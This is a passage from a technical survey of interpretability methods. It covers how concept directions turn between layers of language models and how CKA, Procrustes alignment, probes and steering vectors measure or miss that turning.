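| Correlation of each feature's activity across the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The recovery in the first row may mean only that the rotation has lined up the directions of high variance. In a smaller model that McCann also studied, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on the same measure. The second row is a stricter test because it measures whether features respond to the same text. There, the rotation recovers a substantial part of the agreement, but far from all of it.

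One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any alignment, the directions in two models' autoencoders matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 4,096 random ones would have a cosine of about 0.16. The high cosine may instead come from how the autoencoders were trained, if they started from the same random directions and stayed near them.

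McCann also took three steering vectors from one model, including one for sentiment, and added them unrotated to the other models. They disturbed those models' output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. The companion post lists as predictions that rotating the vectors first would fix this and that the pattern holds for models of 10 billion parameters or more.

Murphy and Brostow tested rotated steering vectors on other models. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. Across language models from five families, the debiased CKA between these sets of directions was 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors for 300 other words.

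A vector that promotes "dog" also affects related words such as "puppy". At middle depth, these side effects had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vector when the vector was transferred by the rotation, and 0.85 when it was transferred by the best unrestricted linear map. Adding rescaling along individual axes to the rotation raised the correlation to 0.84, so rescaling accounted for most of the gap.

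The transfer also worked between text and images. When Murphy and Brostow rotated a language model's vectors into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, it named the new object instead of the one in the photo 87% of the time. With its own vectors, it did so 99% of the time.

Agreement was weaker with image classifiers that had never seen text. A rotated vector from a language model had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and the best linear map reached only 27%, so the rotation captured most of what any linear map could transfer. Even when a high CKA correctly indicates that two models are nearly rotations of each other, a researcher must still find the rotation before moving a vector between them.

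### Layers whose axes matter

The argument that the next layer can undo a change fails when an elementwise nonlinearity comes first, such as ReLU, which sets each negative activation to zero. Applied to the four-example layer, ReLU gives (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and both concepts remain readable. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees first, ReLU gives (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). Examples 3 and 4 are now identical although only one of them has b, and no later layer can separate them.

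*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies the symmetries of a nonlinearity σ, meaning the invertible matrices A such that σ(xA) = σ(x)B for some invertible B, which the next layer can undo. For ReLU, Klabunde and colleagues report that these matrices are permutations of the units combined with positive rescaling of each unit. *Relative Representations* (2024) adds that for GELU and sigmoid, every such matrix is also a permutation times a diagonal matrix.

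For GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, only permutations are harmless. Even rescaling causes a change that no fixed factor in the next layer can undo, because doubling an input of 1 multiplies the output by 2.3, while doubling an input of −1 multiplies it by 0.29.

Transformers contain layers of this kind too. Each multilayer perceptron (MLP) block passes its activations through a nonlinearity between reading the residual stream and writing to it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) shows that renumbering these hidden units, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the block's function the same. Renumbering also makes no difference to training with plain gradient descent or Adam. A general rotation of the hidden units preserves neither the function nor the course of training.

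For such layers, Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, propose a measure that ignores permutations but not rotations. When two layers have the same width, it pairs their units one to one, like the permutation-only distance of Williams and colleagues. When the widths differ, a unit can divide its weight among several partners. A version based on correlations instead of distances gives the average correlation between partners, with 1 for a perfect match. Here are its values for the four changes to the four-example layer:

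| Change | CCA | Linear CKA | Soft matching correlation | Harmless before ReLU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rotated by 30° | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | No |
| Unit 2 tripled | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | Yes |
| Sheared | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | No |

Only soft matching correlation stays at 1 under the two harmless changes and no others. CKA does not detect the rotation, and it falls under a rescaling that the next layer could easily undo.

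Khosla and Williams used the measure to test whether separately trained image networks settle on similar axes. They gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random orientation and compared them with another network's at each step. The match was best in the original axes and declined steadily with rotation, in both early and late layers. The same happened between networks with different architectures or different training datasets.

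The residual streams McCann studied showed no such preference. The best-fitting rotations between Pythia models were only about 7% closer to the nearest permutation than to the identity, as expected for a random rotation.

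## Do concept directions turn between layers of real language models?

Concept directions turn a long way between the layers of real language models. Estimates for neighbouring layers range from about 30 degrees to more than 55, although noise inflates some of these figures. Many concepts also appear to turn together, which is the kind of change that CKA does not detect. These angles are meaningful because all the measurements compare layers of one model's residual stream.

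### CKA and a concept direction on the same vectors

van der Ben and colleagues computed both CKA and the cosines of one concept direction from the same data. They studied Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, and Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42. Each model wrote a set of short stories, nine for each of 171 emotions, which conveyed the emotion without naming it. Both models then read both sets. The analysis had four steps:

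1. For each emotion, average the residual-stream activations at each layer over all the tokens (words or word fragments) in its nine stories. This gives one vector per emotion and layer.
2. Find the main directions in which 40 neutral stories differ at that layer, and remove them from every emotion vector.
3. Stack each layer's 171 emotion vectors into a matrix, and compute linear CKA for every pair of layers.
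4. Find each layer's direction for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and compute the cosines between layers.

Each row of these matrices represents an emotion concept rather than an example, so CKA measures whether the emotions keep the same arrangement relative to one another.

| Model and stories | CKA between layers | Cosines between valence directions |
|---|---|---|
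| Gemma, Gemma's stories | At least 0.73 for every pair | Up to about 0.55 in size for neighbouring layers |
| Apertus, its own stories | Near 1 within layers 2–11, as low as 0.33 elsewhere | Never above 0.49 in size |
| Apertus, Gemma's stories | Near 1 within layers 2–11, as low as 0.58 elsewhere | 0.35 to 0.57 within layers 2–11, noisy later |

Judging by the cosines, the valence direction in Gemma appears to turn by at least 57 degrees at every step, while the arrangement of the emotions changes only gradually. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that similarity between layers does not guarantee a shared valence direction. The algebra of CKA supports that conclusion regardless of the data, but these cosines could be low even if the valence direction had not turned.

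One reason is how they found the valence direction. They used the first principal component of the 171 vectors wherever its scores correlated significantly with human ratings of valence. But the first component can change abruptly even when no concept moves. Suppose two uncorrelated directions have variances of 1.1 and 1.0 at one layer, and 1.0 and 1.1 at the next. The first component turns 90 degrees, from the first direction to the second, while CKA between the two layers is 2.2/2.21, or about 0.995.

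Something similar may have happened in Gemma. On its own stories, the correlation between the first component and valence fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. In later layers it moved above and below the threshold for significance, which is about 0.15 for 171 emotions. In layers where it was below the threshold, the valence direction was instead the vector that correlated best with the ratings. With 171 emotions and a few thousand units, some vector fits any set of ratings perfectly, so the chosen vector may be mostly noise. Switching between this vector and the first component could also lower the cosine between neighbouring layers.

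van der Ben and colleagues suggest themselves that the directions in Apertus may be noise on that model's own stories. The choice of stories clearly mattered, since Gemma's stories gave more consistent directions in both models, while CKA was similar for both sets. Estimating each layer's direction twice, from separate stories, would have shown how much of the apparent turning was noise. The study reports no such check.

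The last ten layers of Apertus give stronger evidence that the valence direction turns. In every layer from 22 to 31, the first component's correlation with valence on the model's own stories was between 0.59 and 0.72, so the definition did not change and the component did track valence. CKA also stayed high among these layers, but no two of their valence directions had a cosine above 0.49.

### Did Gemma keep its valence information?

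van der Ben and colleagues also infer that Gemma preserved its valence information after layer 16, because CKA stayed high when the correlation collapsed. CKA cannot establish this. By the deletion formula, a score of 0.73 is compatible with losing a component that accounts for 47% of the layer's summed squared variances. CKA between layers 16 and 17 is probably well above that minimum, since it changed smoothly with depth, but even a score of 0.95 would allow for the loss of a component accounting for about 10%.

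A high CKA score can have little to do with valence. In Apertus, CKA was close to 1 throughout layers 2 to 11, but in each of those layers the first component's correlation with valence on the model's own stories was below 0.02. Something other than valence dominated the variance in those layers, and therefore dominated CKA.

Having only 171 rows also inflates CKA in layers this wide, but not enough to hide every difference, since the score in Apertus was 0.33. The valence information may well have survived in Gemma, for instance on the second or third component. One could check by training a valence probe on some of the emotions and testing it on the others.

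### Seventeen concepts in 29 models

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured directions in many more models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The 17 concepts included sentiment, negation and urgency. For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of paragraphs. Both paragraphs in a pair were on the same topic, but only one was meant to express the concept. The direction at each layer was the difference in means between the two groups' activations at the last token.

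Henry then divided each model into zones in which a concept forms. The zones are based on a separation score, which is the distance between the two class means at a layer relative to the spread within the classes. Each zone surrounds a peak in this score and runs from one low point to the next, and together the zones cover the whole model. A concept had 2.21 zones on average.

The absolute cosine between a concept's direction at the start of a zone and its direction at the end averaged 0.285 over the 493 combinations of concept and model, or about 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 for 15.4%. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B, with no clear trend by size. Random directions in a layer of 4,096 units would average about 0.012, so the directions at the two ends of a zone are usually still related. Because Henry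 used absolute values, a complete reversal would count as no turn.

The average depends on where the zones begin and end, since directions have more room to turn in a wide zone. Single steps between neighbouring layers largely avoid this problem. The largest step averaged a cosine of 0.62, or about 52 degrees. Henry describes a direction as settled by the end of its zone, but in the next step the cosine still averaged only 0.83, or 34 degrees. (That figure leaves out zones that end at the model's last layer, which have no next step.)

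### How much of this is noise?

Henry measured noise by splitting each concept's pairs in half and estimating the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970, far above 0.285. But Henry made this check at the layer where separation peaks. Estimates are noisier at the start of a zone, where separation is weaker, so Henry notes that the comparison with 0.970 overstates the evidence that directions turn.

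If a direction does not turn, the cosine between two independent estimates of it is about the geometric mean of their split-half cosines. The split-half cosine is 0.970 at the end of the zone, so it would have to be about 0.08 at the start for noise alone to lower the cosine between the two estimates to 0.285. Said and colleagues found a value almost that low for Yoruba text, so noise could explain individual cases, but it is unlikely to explain an average over 29 models.

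An eighth model, gemma-2-2b, had a split-half cosine of only 0.760 even at the peak, though a trained probe could still read its concepts easily. Henry attributes the instability to Gemma-2 spreading the difference between paired texts over many directions, and estimates that this model needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction.

A further test supports the directions at the ends of the zones. Henry removed them from the activations and measured how well the final layer still separated the two classes. The separation fell by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The 66.3% figure excludes 21 combinations, mostly in two GPT-2 models, in which removing the concept direction did not reduce the separation.

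A concept's direction can change while the class means stay just as far apart along the old direction. Suppose the difference in means at the start of a zone is (1, 0), and later layers add (0, 3.4) to it. The cosine between the old direction and the new one, (1, 3.4), is 0.28, close to Henry's average. But the class means are still 1 apart along the old direction, so an old probe could keep working if the noise along its direction had not grown. A rotation would instead reduce that separation by moving part of the difference out of the old direction. Henry's cosines alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

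### Risk-taking directions

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared directions for risk-taking a fixed number of layers apart. They extracted the directions in nine ways from four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The sources included instructions to take or avoid risks, descriptions of thrill-seeking people and the models' own choices in gambling-like tasks. Most of the directions were differences in means at the last token of the prompt.

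In all four models, the absolute cosine between a concept's direction at one layer and its direction two layers away was about 0.5. At a distance of eight layers, it was close to chance. A risk direction taken from the middle of one of these models is therefore about as similar to a random direction as to the one the same method finds eight layers later.

One method gave a far more stable direction. The researchers had the model respond as a bold, risk-seeking character and averaged its activations over the responses. The resulting direction still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with its counterpart 14 to 16 layers away. Averaging over many tokens may capture something more persistent than the last token does, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since van der Ben and colleagues also averaged over tokens and found low cosines. Two directions for the same broad concept in the same model can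 behave very differently, so a single figure for how fast the "risk-taking" direction turns would be misleading.

How far a direction stays aligned across layers matters because the best layer for reading a concept may not be the best layer for changing it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. The probes predicted preferences best at layer 32, but steering had most of its effect between layers 17 and 26. The effect peaked at layer 23, where adding the preference direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's controlled the choice almost completely.

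The gap between the two best layers does not show whether the preference direction turns between them, because steering at layer 32 may come too late to affect the choice. If the direction turned as fast as most of the risk directions, the layer 32 vector would be nearly useless nine layers earlier, but if it stayed aligned, the same vector could be used at both layers.

### Do concepts turn together?

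*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) tests whether one rotation can account for the movement of many concept directions. Oskin trained nine models with the size and basic design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 768 units, and analysed the five that trained successfully. For each pair of neighbouring layers, Oskin used Procrustes alignment to fit a rotation to about 250,000 ordinary token activations, without using the concept directions.

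This rotation mapped the concept directions from one layer to the next with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 assuming they stay fixed. The directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer. A single rotation for each pair of layers kept 98–99% of the agreement on different inputs, so the rotation hardly depended on the text.

These figures can be converted into angles. Suppose all the directions have the same length and R² is one minus the squared error divided by the total squared length. If every prediction misses by an angle t, then

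R² = 2 cos t − 1.

For a turn of 29 degrees this gives 0.75, close to the reported 0.76. An R² of 0.93 corresponds to each direction being about 15 degrees from its predicted place, so the shared rotation accounts for roughly 70% of the squared movement. The remainder could be relative movement between concepts, stretching or estimation noise. Oskin does not describe which concepts the measurement covers or how their directions were estimated, so it is hard to say which is most likely.

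Oskin's 29 degrees is also much less than Henry's figure for the original GPT-2, which has the same number of layers and units. Henry reports a rate of 0.586 per layer, measured as one minus the cosine, or about 66 degrees. The two models were trained differently, but so large a gap suggests that the way researchers estimate directions affects how far they seem to turn. Henry suggests that directions turn fastest in shallow models because those models have fewer layers in which to form a concept, but depth cannot be the only cause, since opt-125m also has 12 layers and had a rate of only 0.189.

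The risk-taking directions provide separate evidence that concepts turn together. Kocielnik and colleagues compared directions from different extraction methods at the same layer. The kinds of method in each pair explained 60% of the variation in the cosines between directions, and layer depth explained 4.5%. The directions therefore kept roughly the same angles to one another even as most of them turned between layers. Comparing them at the same layer cancels the turn they share. Averaging each direction over layers first mixes vectors that are nearly at right angles, and it changed the cosines about eightfold.

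The stable persona direction does not rule out a shared rotation, because one rotation can turn some directions much further than others. The emotion vectors are also consistent with a shared rotation, since their arrangement changes slowly while one of its axes seems to turn quickly, but only if noise and switching components do not explain the low cosines.

### How layers that only add can turn a direction

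Oskin also found that token activations change mainly by addition, which seems to contradict the result about rotation. The best-fitting rotation captured only 38% of the change in the activations from layer 8 to layer 11. About 64% of the content at layer 11 was new, meaning that no rotation of the layer 8 activations could produce it. The activations also became 1.74 times as long, and a rotation cannot change lengths.

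The two findings are compatible because new content can make up most of each token's activation without affecting the difference between two averages. Suppose examples with a concept lie at (1, 0) and examples without it at (−1, 0), on two of a layer's many axes. The next block does two things:

1. It adds (0, 0.55) to the examples with the concept and (0, −0.55) to the others. The difference in means changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1.1), a turn of 29 degrees.
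2. It adds content to each example along other axes. This content is 1.5 times as long as the original activation and has nothing to do with the concept.

The new, unrelated content now makes up about 63% of each activation's squared length, but it averages out within each class and so doesn't change the difference in means. The activations have changed mostly through added content, and the concept direction has turned by 29 degrees.

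Oskin attributes the turn to the part of a block's output that depends linearly on its input. If h is the incoming activation and the block adds approximately Ah, the linear part of the new activation is (I + A)h. Like any invertible matrix, I + A splits into a rotation (or reflection) and a stretch. If A is symmetric (equal to its transpose) and not so large that I + A reverses some directions, I + A only stretches. The concept directions turn because A is far from symmetric.

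The antisymmetric share of A was about 0.68 in the trained models, compared with 0.71 for a random matrix. The turning therefore needs no special mechanism, since a typical matrix without symmetry would also turn the directions. Oskin also trained new models with a fixed 90-degree rotation inserted halfway through the network. Their concept directions still turned by 28.7 degrees per layer within the first half.

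### What CKA would make of the shared turn

Oskin reports no CKA scores, but we can infer that the shared part of this movement would not lower them, because rotation does not change CKA. CKA between neighbouring layers would probably still be below 1, because the new content and any uneven stretching alter the Gram matrix.

Turns of 29 degrees can add up quickly. If each turn were in a direction unrelated to the last, the cosines would multiply, and after eight layers a concept direction would be about 70 degrees from where it started (a cosine of 0.34). If all the turns were in the same plane, it would be nearly at right angles to its starting point after three layers. In both cases, CKA would be the same as if the shared turns had never happened.

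## How can a concept be tracked from layer to layer?

Tracking a concept takes several measurements, because different questions tolerate different changes between layers.

| Question | Measure | Changes it ignores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I reuse this vector as it stands? | Cosine between the old and new directions; transfer of the old probe | No rotations | A concept that is intact but rotated |
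| Did the whole layer turn together? | Procrustes alignment, then cosine | One rotation or reflection shared by the whole layer | Whether a saved vector still works |
| Did this concept move relative to the others? | The gap left after alignment | The same | Which of two concepts moved |
| Is the concept still linearly readable? | A fresh probe at the new layer | Any invertible linear map | How far the direction turned |
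| Did a concept with several directions move? | Principal angles | Any change of axes within the concept's subspace | Movement inside that subspace |
| Does the model use the direction? | Steering or removal | Depends on the intervention | Other directions that do the same job |

### Reusing a vector as it stands

The cosine compares the concept's directions at two layers. Probe transfer applies the probe weights from one layer to the activations at another and measures how well the scores predict the concept. Neither method corrects for a rotation between layers, but they can still give different results.

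Gilg and colleagues trained preference probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B, computed the cosine between each pair of weight vectors, and tested every probe on the activations of every other layer. Their transfer matrix records how well each probe's scores correlate with the model's preferences on held-out tasks.

| Layers compared | Cosine between probes | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring layers between 29 and 59 | At least 0.8 | Close to that of a probe trained at the layer |
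| Any two layers between 29 and 59 | At least 0.5 | Close to that of a probe trained at the layer |
| A layer from 2 to 17 and one from 29 to 59 | Near 0 | Poor |

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the two measures agree and that preference lies on a single axis that is stable across most of the network. The second row does not quite support this, because a cosine of 0.5 means the directions are 60 degrees apart. Some of these probes would look unfit for reuse if judged by cosine alone, but they predict preferences almost as well as a probe trained at the layer where they are reused.

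The disagreement is possible because transfer depends on the layer's variance and the cosine doesn't. If w and w′ are two sets of probe weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between their scores is

wᵀΣw′ / √(wᵀΣw × w′ᵀΣw′).

Take two uncorrelated units, the first with variance 1, and two probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1.73). The cosine between the weights is 0.5, but if the second unit has variance 0.01, it hardly affects the probes' scores, and their correlation is 0.985. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.2) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the second unit has variance 100, the correlation between the scores is only 0.44. A small change in a probe's direction can therefore change its scores a lot when a few units have very large variance.

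A correlation also stays the same when every score rises by a constant or grows by a constant factor. A monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score could therefore fail at a layer where the transfer matrix looks perfect. Measuring accuracy with the old threshold would show whether the threshold can be reused along with the weights.

### Aligning two layers

Procrustes alignment separates a rotation of the whole layer from the movement of one concept. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers of equal width, computed on the same examples.

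1. Record X and Y on a large sample of ordinary text, and centre both.
2. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ.
3. Set R = UVᵀ. This is the orthogonal matrix that brings XR closest to Y.
4. Estimate the concept direction d at the first layer, using labelled examples that played no part in fitting R. Carry it to the second layer by computing Rᵀd.
5. Estimate the direction afresh at the second layer, and take its cosine with Rᵀd.

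Expanding the squared error ||XR − Y||_F² shows why step 3 works. The error equals ||X||_F² + ||Y||_F² minus twice the trace of RᵀXᵀY (the sum of its diagonal entries). Only the trace depends on R, so minimizing the error means maximizing the trace. Substituting USVᵀ for XᵀY turns the trace into Σsᵢmᵢᵢ, where the sᵢ are the singular values and the mᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix M = VᵀRᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when M is the identity, which gives R = UVᵀ.

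Linear CKA starts from the same matrix. Its numerator, ||YᵀX||_F², is the sum of the squared singular values, so it uses S and discards U and V, which contain the rotation.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) rotates a model's activations for other languages towards those for English, and credits the solution to a 1966 paper by Schönemann. *Rotate2Think* (2026) gives the steps for moving a single activation instead of a direction: subtract the first set's mean, rotate, and add the second set's mean. A difference in means needs only the rotation, because the layer's mean cancels.

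Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, applied the method to a case where the starting direction is known exactly. Their small transformer, with 8 layers of 256 units, solves logic puzzles. At the input, it adds a learned vector to each token to mark its role, such as a fact or the conclusion of a rule. The cosine similarity between the activations and these role vectors fell with depth. A rotation back to the input space, fitted on a separate calibration sample, recovered much of the lost similarity. But the calibration sample contained the same role vectors, so this is a weaker test than Oskin's, which fitted the rotation only on ordinary token activations.

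### Two runs on the four-example layer

Swapping the two units of the four-example layer gives an XᵀY with rows (0, 4) and (4, 0). One decomposition has U with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), S with 4 in both diagonal entries, and V equal to the identity, so R is the swap. R maps the difference in means for a from (2, 0) to (0, 2), which matches the fresh estimate, so the raw cosine is 0 and the aligned cosine is 1.

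The swap is a reflection, so a procedure that allowed only proper rotations would miss it. Linear CKA is invariant to reflections as well as rotations, and there is usually no reason to exclude reflections from the procedure.

In the second run, concept a turns 45 degrees towards b while b stays in place. Y then has the rows (0.71, 1.71), (0.71, −0.29), (−0.71, 0.29) and (−0.71, −1.71), and XᵀY has the rows (2.83, 2.83) and (0, 4). The best-fitting R is a rotation by 22.5 degrees, with rows (0.92, 0.38) and (−0.38, 0.92).

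| Change | Concept | Raw cosine | Aligned cosine | Angle left after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units swapped | a | 0 | 1 | 0° |
| Units swapped | b | 0 | 1 | 0° |
| a turned 45° towards b | a | 0.71 | 0.92 | 22.5° |
| a turned 45° towards b | b | 1 | 0.92 | 22.5° |

A gap remains after alignment, as it should, but alignment splits it equally between the two concepts. R turned halfway, so concept a ends up 22.5 degrees short of its new position and concept b ends up 22.5 degrees past its own. Adding more uncorrelated units to the layer would not change this.

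### Interpreting the gap

The equal split occurs because a and b have equal variance. With variances v_a and v_b and a turn of t, the fitted rotation has the angle θ given by

tan θ = v_a sin t / (v_a cos t + v_b).

If b has ten times the variance of a, R turns by only 3.8 degrees, which leaves a gap of 41.2 degrees for a and 3.8 for b. If a has ten times the variance of b, the gaps are reversed, and b appears to have moved even though it stayed in place. The gap after alignment is therefore good evidence that two concepts have moved relative to each other, but poor evidence of which one moved. Angles to many other concepts in the same layer help to identify it. If one direction has changed its angle to most of the others, and those have kept their angles to one another, that direction is probably the one that moved.

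Stretching also leaves a gap. Tripling unit 2 makes R the identity, but the concept "both a and b" still turns by 27 degrees. Fitting more flexible maps can show how much of a gap comes from stretching. When Murphy and Brostow transferred steering vectors between models, rescaling accounted for most of the difference between a rotation and the best unrestricted linear map.

Stretching sometimes explains less. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) aligned one model's activations across pairs of prompts. Rescaling each aligned axis improved the fit, but unrestricted linear maps and nonlinear maps still fit clearly better, especially in later layers.

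The gap should also be compared with the gaps for other concepts at the same step. Oskin cites a study by Bhattacharya and Kolli that split each step between layers into a rotation and a remainder in six instruction-tuned models. The remainder was largest at the final step, so a concept with a large gap there may be no different from other concepts.

### Controls

Fitting a rotation takes many examples, because a rotation fitted to only a few can match unrelated layers. In a wide layer of random activations, a few examples lie nearly at right angles and have similar lengths, so some rotation carries any such set almost exactly onto any other. Adding examples reduces this spurious match slowly. For two unrelated layers of Gaussian noise with p units and n examples, where n is much larger than p, the cosine between the rotated first layer XR and the second layer Y, each treated as one long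 list of numbers, is about 0.85√(p/n) on the examples used for the fit. With 768 units, this gives 0.27 for 7,680 examples and 0.05 for the 250,000 that Oskin used. Testing R on text not used in the fit removes the spurious match.

Some directions can be poorly determined even when there are many examples. When a singular value of XᵀY is close to zero, small errors can change how R maps the corresponding direction. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* counts the singular values above 1% of the largest one to estimate roughly how many directions the data determine. A rare, low-variance concept may lie outside those directions.

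An aligned cosine means little until we compare it with a no-movement baseline, the raw cosine, which is calculated as if nothing had rotated. Oskin made this comparison and also ran the opposite check by inserting a known rotation between two layers. The fit recovered that rotation completely.

R's distance from the identity matrix provides a further check. If R turns every direction of a 768-unit layer by 29 degrees, that distance is 13.9, whereas two unrelated orthogonal matrices are about 39 apart. Oskin's shared turn is thus much smaller than expected if the two layers had unrelated coordinates.

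Split-half estimates of a concept's direction at the same layer give a noise floor, which shows how much of the direction's apparent rotation between layers could be estimation error. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed these estimates for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, using synthetic stories and three families of models.

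| Stories per side of each pair | Cosine between independent estimates |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | 0.994–0.995 |

Even the unstable directions estimated from eight stories per side separated new stories well. A story with the concept had an 81% to 93% chance of scoring above one without it.

If two estimates with cosine r differ only by independent sampling error, then r/(1 − r) grows in proportion to the number of examples. Given a cosine of 0.43 with eight stories, this rule predicts 0.92 with 128, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues found, and 0.98 with 500, slightly below the reported figure. Researchers can use the rule to decide how much more data a noisy direction needs.

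We have to measure noise at both layers. If the concept direction doesn't turn between them, the expected cosine is the geometric mean of their split-half cosines. For split-half cosines of 0.7 and 0.9, that mean is 0.79. Dividing an observed cosine of 0.6 by 0.79 gives 0.76, so the turn is closer to 41 degrees than to the 53 degrees calculated from the uncorrected cosine. For this correction, the estimates at the two layers should come from different halves of the examples. Henry used the same texts at every layer. The residual stream carries the peculiarities of those texts forward, so the estimates can share errors that raise their cosine.

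*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) takes the standard deviation of a random cosine, 1/√p, as the chance level, which is 0.016 to 0.020 for its models. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three kinds of cue in the prompt had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, far above chance on any reasonable benchmark, although they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41.

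For smaller cosines, 1/√p can be too low a threshold, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If sampling noise varies across directions in the same way, the cosine between two pure-noise estimates has a standard deviation of 1/√R_p, where R_p is the participation ratio. Oskin's 768-unit models had a participation ratio of about 25 in the layers where concepts form, which gives a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.036. Shuffling the concept labels separately for each layer and re-estimating the directions gives a benchmark that accounts for this uneven variance.

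A difference in means should run from the examples without the concept to those with it at every layer, so that a negative cosine means the direction has reversed. Henry took absolute values on the grounds that the sign depends only on how one labels the two groups, but the sign can be compared if the labels stay the same at every layer. In Gemma-3 4B, for example, the vectors for two cues had a cosine of −0.84, which an absolute value would turn into strong agreement. Principal components have no natural sign, so we have to choose the one that makes the scores correlate positively with the labels.

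### Fresh probes and concepts with several directions

Training a new probe at each layer shows whether a concept is still linearly readable there, no matter how the representation has rotated or stretched. Gilg and colleagues' probe at layer 2 already predicted preferences with a correlation of about 0.6, although probes from such early layers transferred poorly to late ones. The preference information was available in both early and late layers, but along different directions.

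A fresh probe can also be accurate without detecting the concept. At layer 32, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. Accuracy barely fell on new tasks of familiar kinds, but on topics left out of training it collapsed after the first removal. The later probes had mostly learned which topics the model prefers. A test of whether a concept has survived should therefore leave whole topics out of training, not just individual examples. If two probes are equally accurate, comparing their scores example by example, as in the single-task formula of Harvey and colleagues, shows whether they make the same mistakes.

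The removal experiment also suggested that preference has more than one useful direction. Across different personas, the second probe tracked preferences almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. When a concept has several directions, following only one of them from layer to layer can mislead. If the concept occupies the plane of axes 1 and 2 at both layers, its strongest direction may be axis 1 at one layer and axis 2 at the other. The cosine between those two directions is 0, even though the plane is the same.

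Principal angles compare the planes instead. Let the columns of Q₁ be an orthonormal basis for the concept's k-dimensional subspace at the first layer, and let Q₂ be the same for the second. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the k principal angles. In the example above, both cosines are 1. If the second layer used axes 1 and 3, the cosines would be 1 and 0, because the planes share one direction and their remaining directions are orthogonal.

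The canonical correlations in CCA are also cosines of principal angles, but between subspaces of example space. The subspaces here lie in activation space, so rotating one layer's activations generally changes the angles. To discount a shared rotation, we can apply R to the first subspace before comparing it with the second. Subspaces also agree more by chance than single vectors do. The largest cosine between two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 768-unit layer is around 0.2, so the benchmark should use random subspaces with the same dimensions as those being compared.

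### Tracking features without labels

All these methods need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders can supply candidates without labels. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* used them to follow features through an image classifier with 12 layers of 192 units, both across layers and over 300 epochs of training (passes through the training data). An autoencoder trained at each layer and checkpoint produced up to 960 features. For each feature at a chosen reference point, the study computed two scores at every other layer and checkpoint:

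- The fixed score applies the reference autoencoder to the new activations and checks whether the feature ranks the images in the same order. Like probe transfer, it can miss a feature that has rotated.
- The independent score trains a new autoencoder and finds the feature whose ranking of the images matches best. It allows rotation, but misses a feature that the new autoencoder failed to learn.

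The study kept the higher of the two. This gives a feature two chances to be found, but the result no longer shows whether the feature stayed in place or rotated. The best match may also be a related feature, such as one for a similar breed of dog.

For comparison, the study computed linear CKA between one reference point, layer 8 after the first epoch, and the other layers and checkpoints. CKA showed one broad trend, while individual features from the same point followed several patterns. Some stayed near one layer, and others spread or shifted to different layers. The comparison is visual and uses a single reference point, so it doesn't show how often CKA misses such changes.

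Across many reference points, features moved mostly early in training and towards earlier layers, by about 2.5 layers on average where the movement was strongest. At most 4% of the features from any reference point moved deeper. This movement is a change in the layer where a feature is easiest to detect, not a rotation of its direction. The study set each feature's detection threshold at half its best similarity elsewhere, so even a feature with only weak matches could appear to have a path. Soft matching distance, which pairs individual units, does not require training autoencoders, but it cannot find features that are spread over many units.

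### Testing whether the model uses the direction

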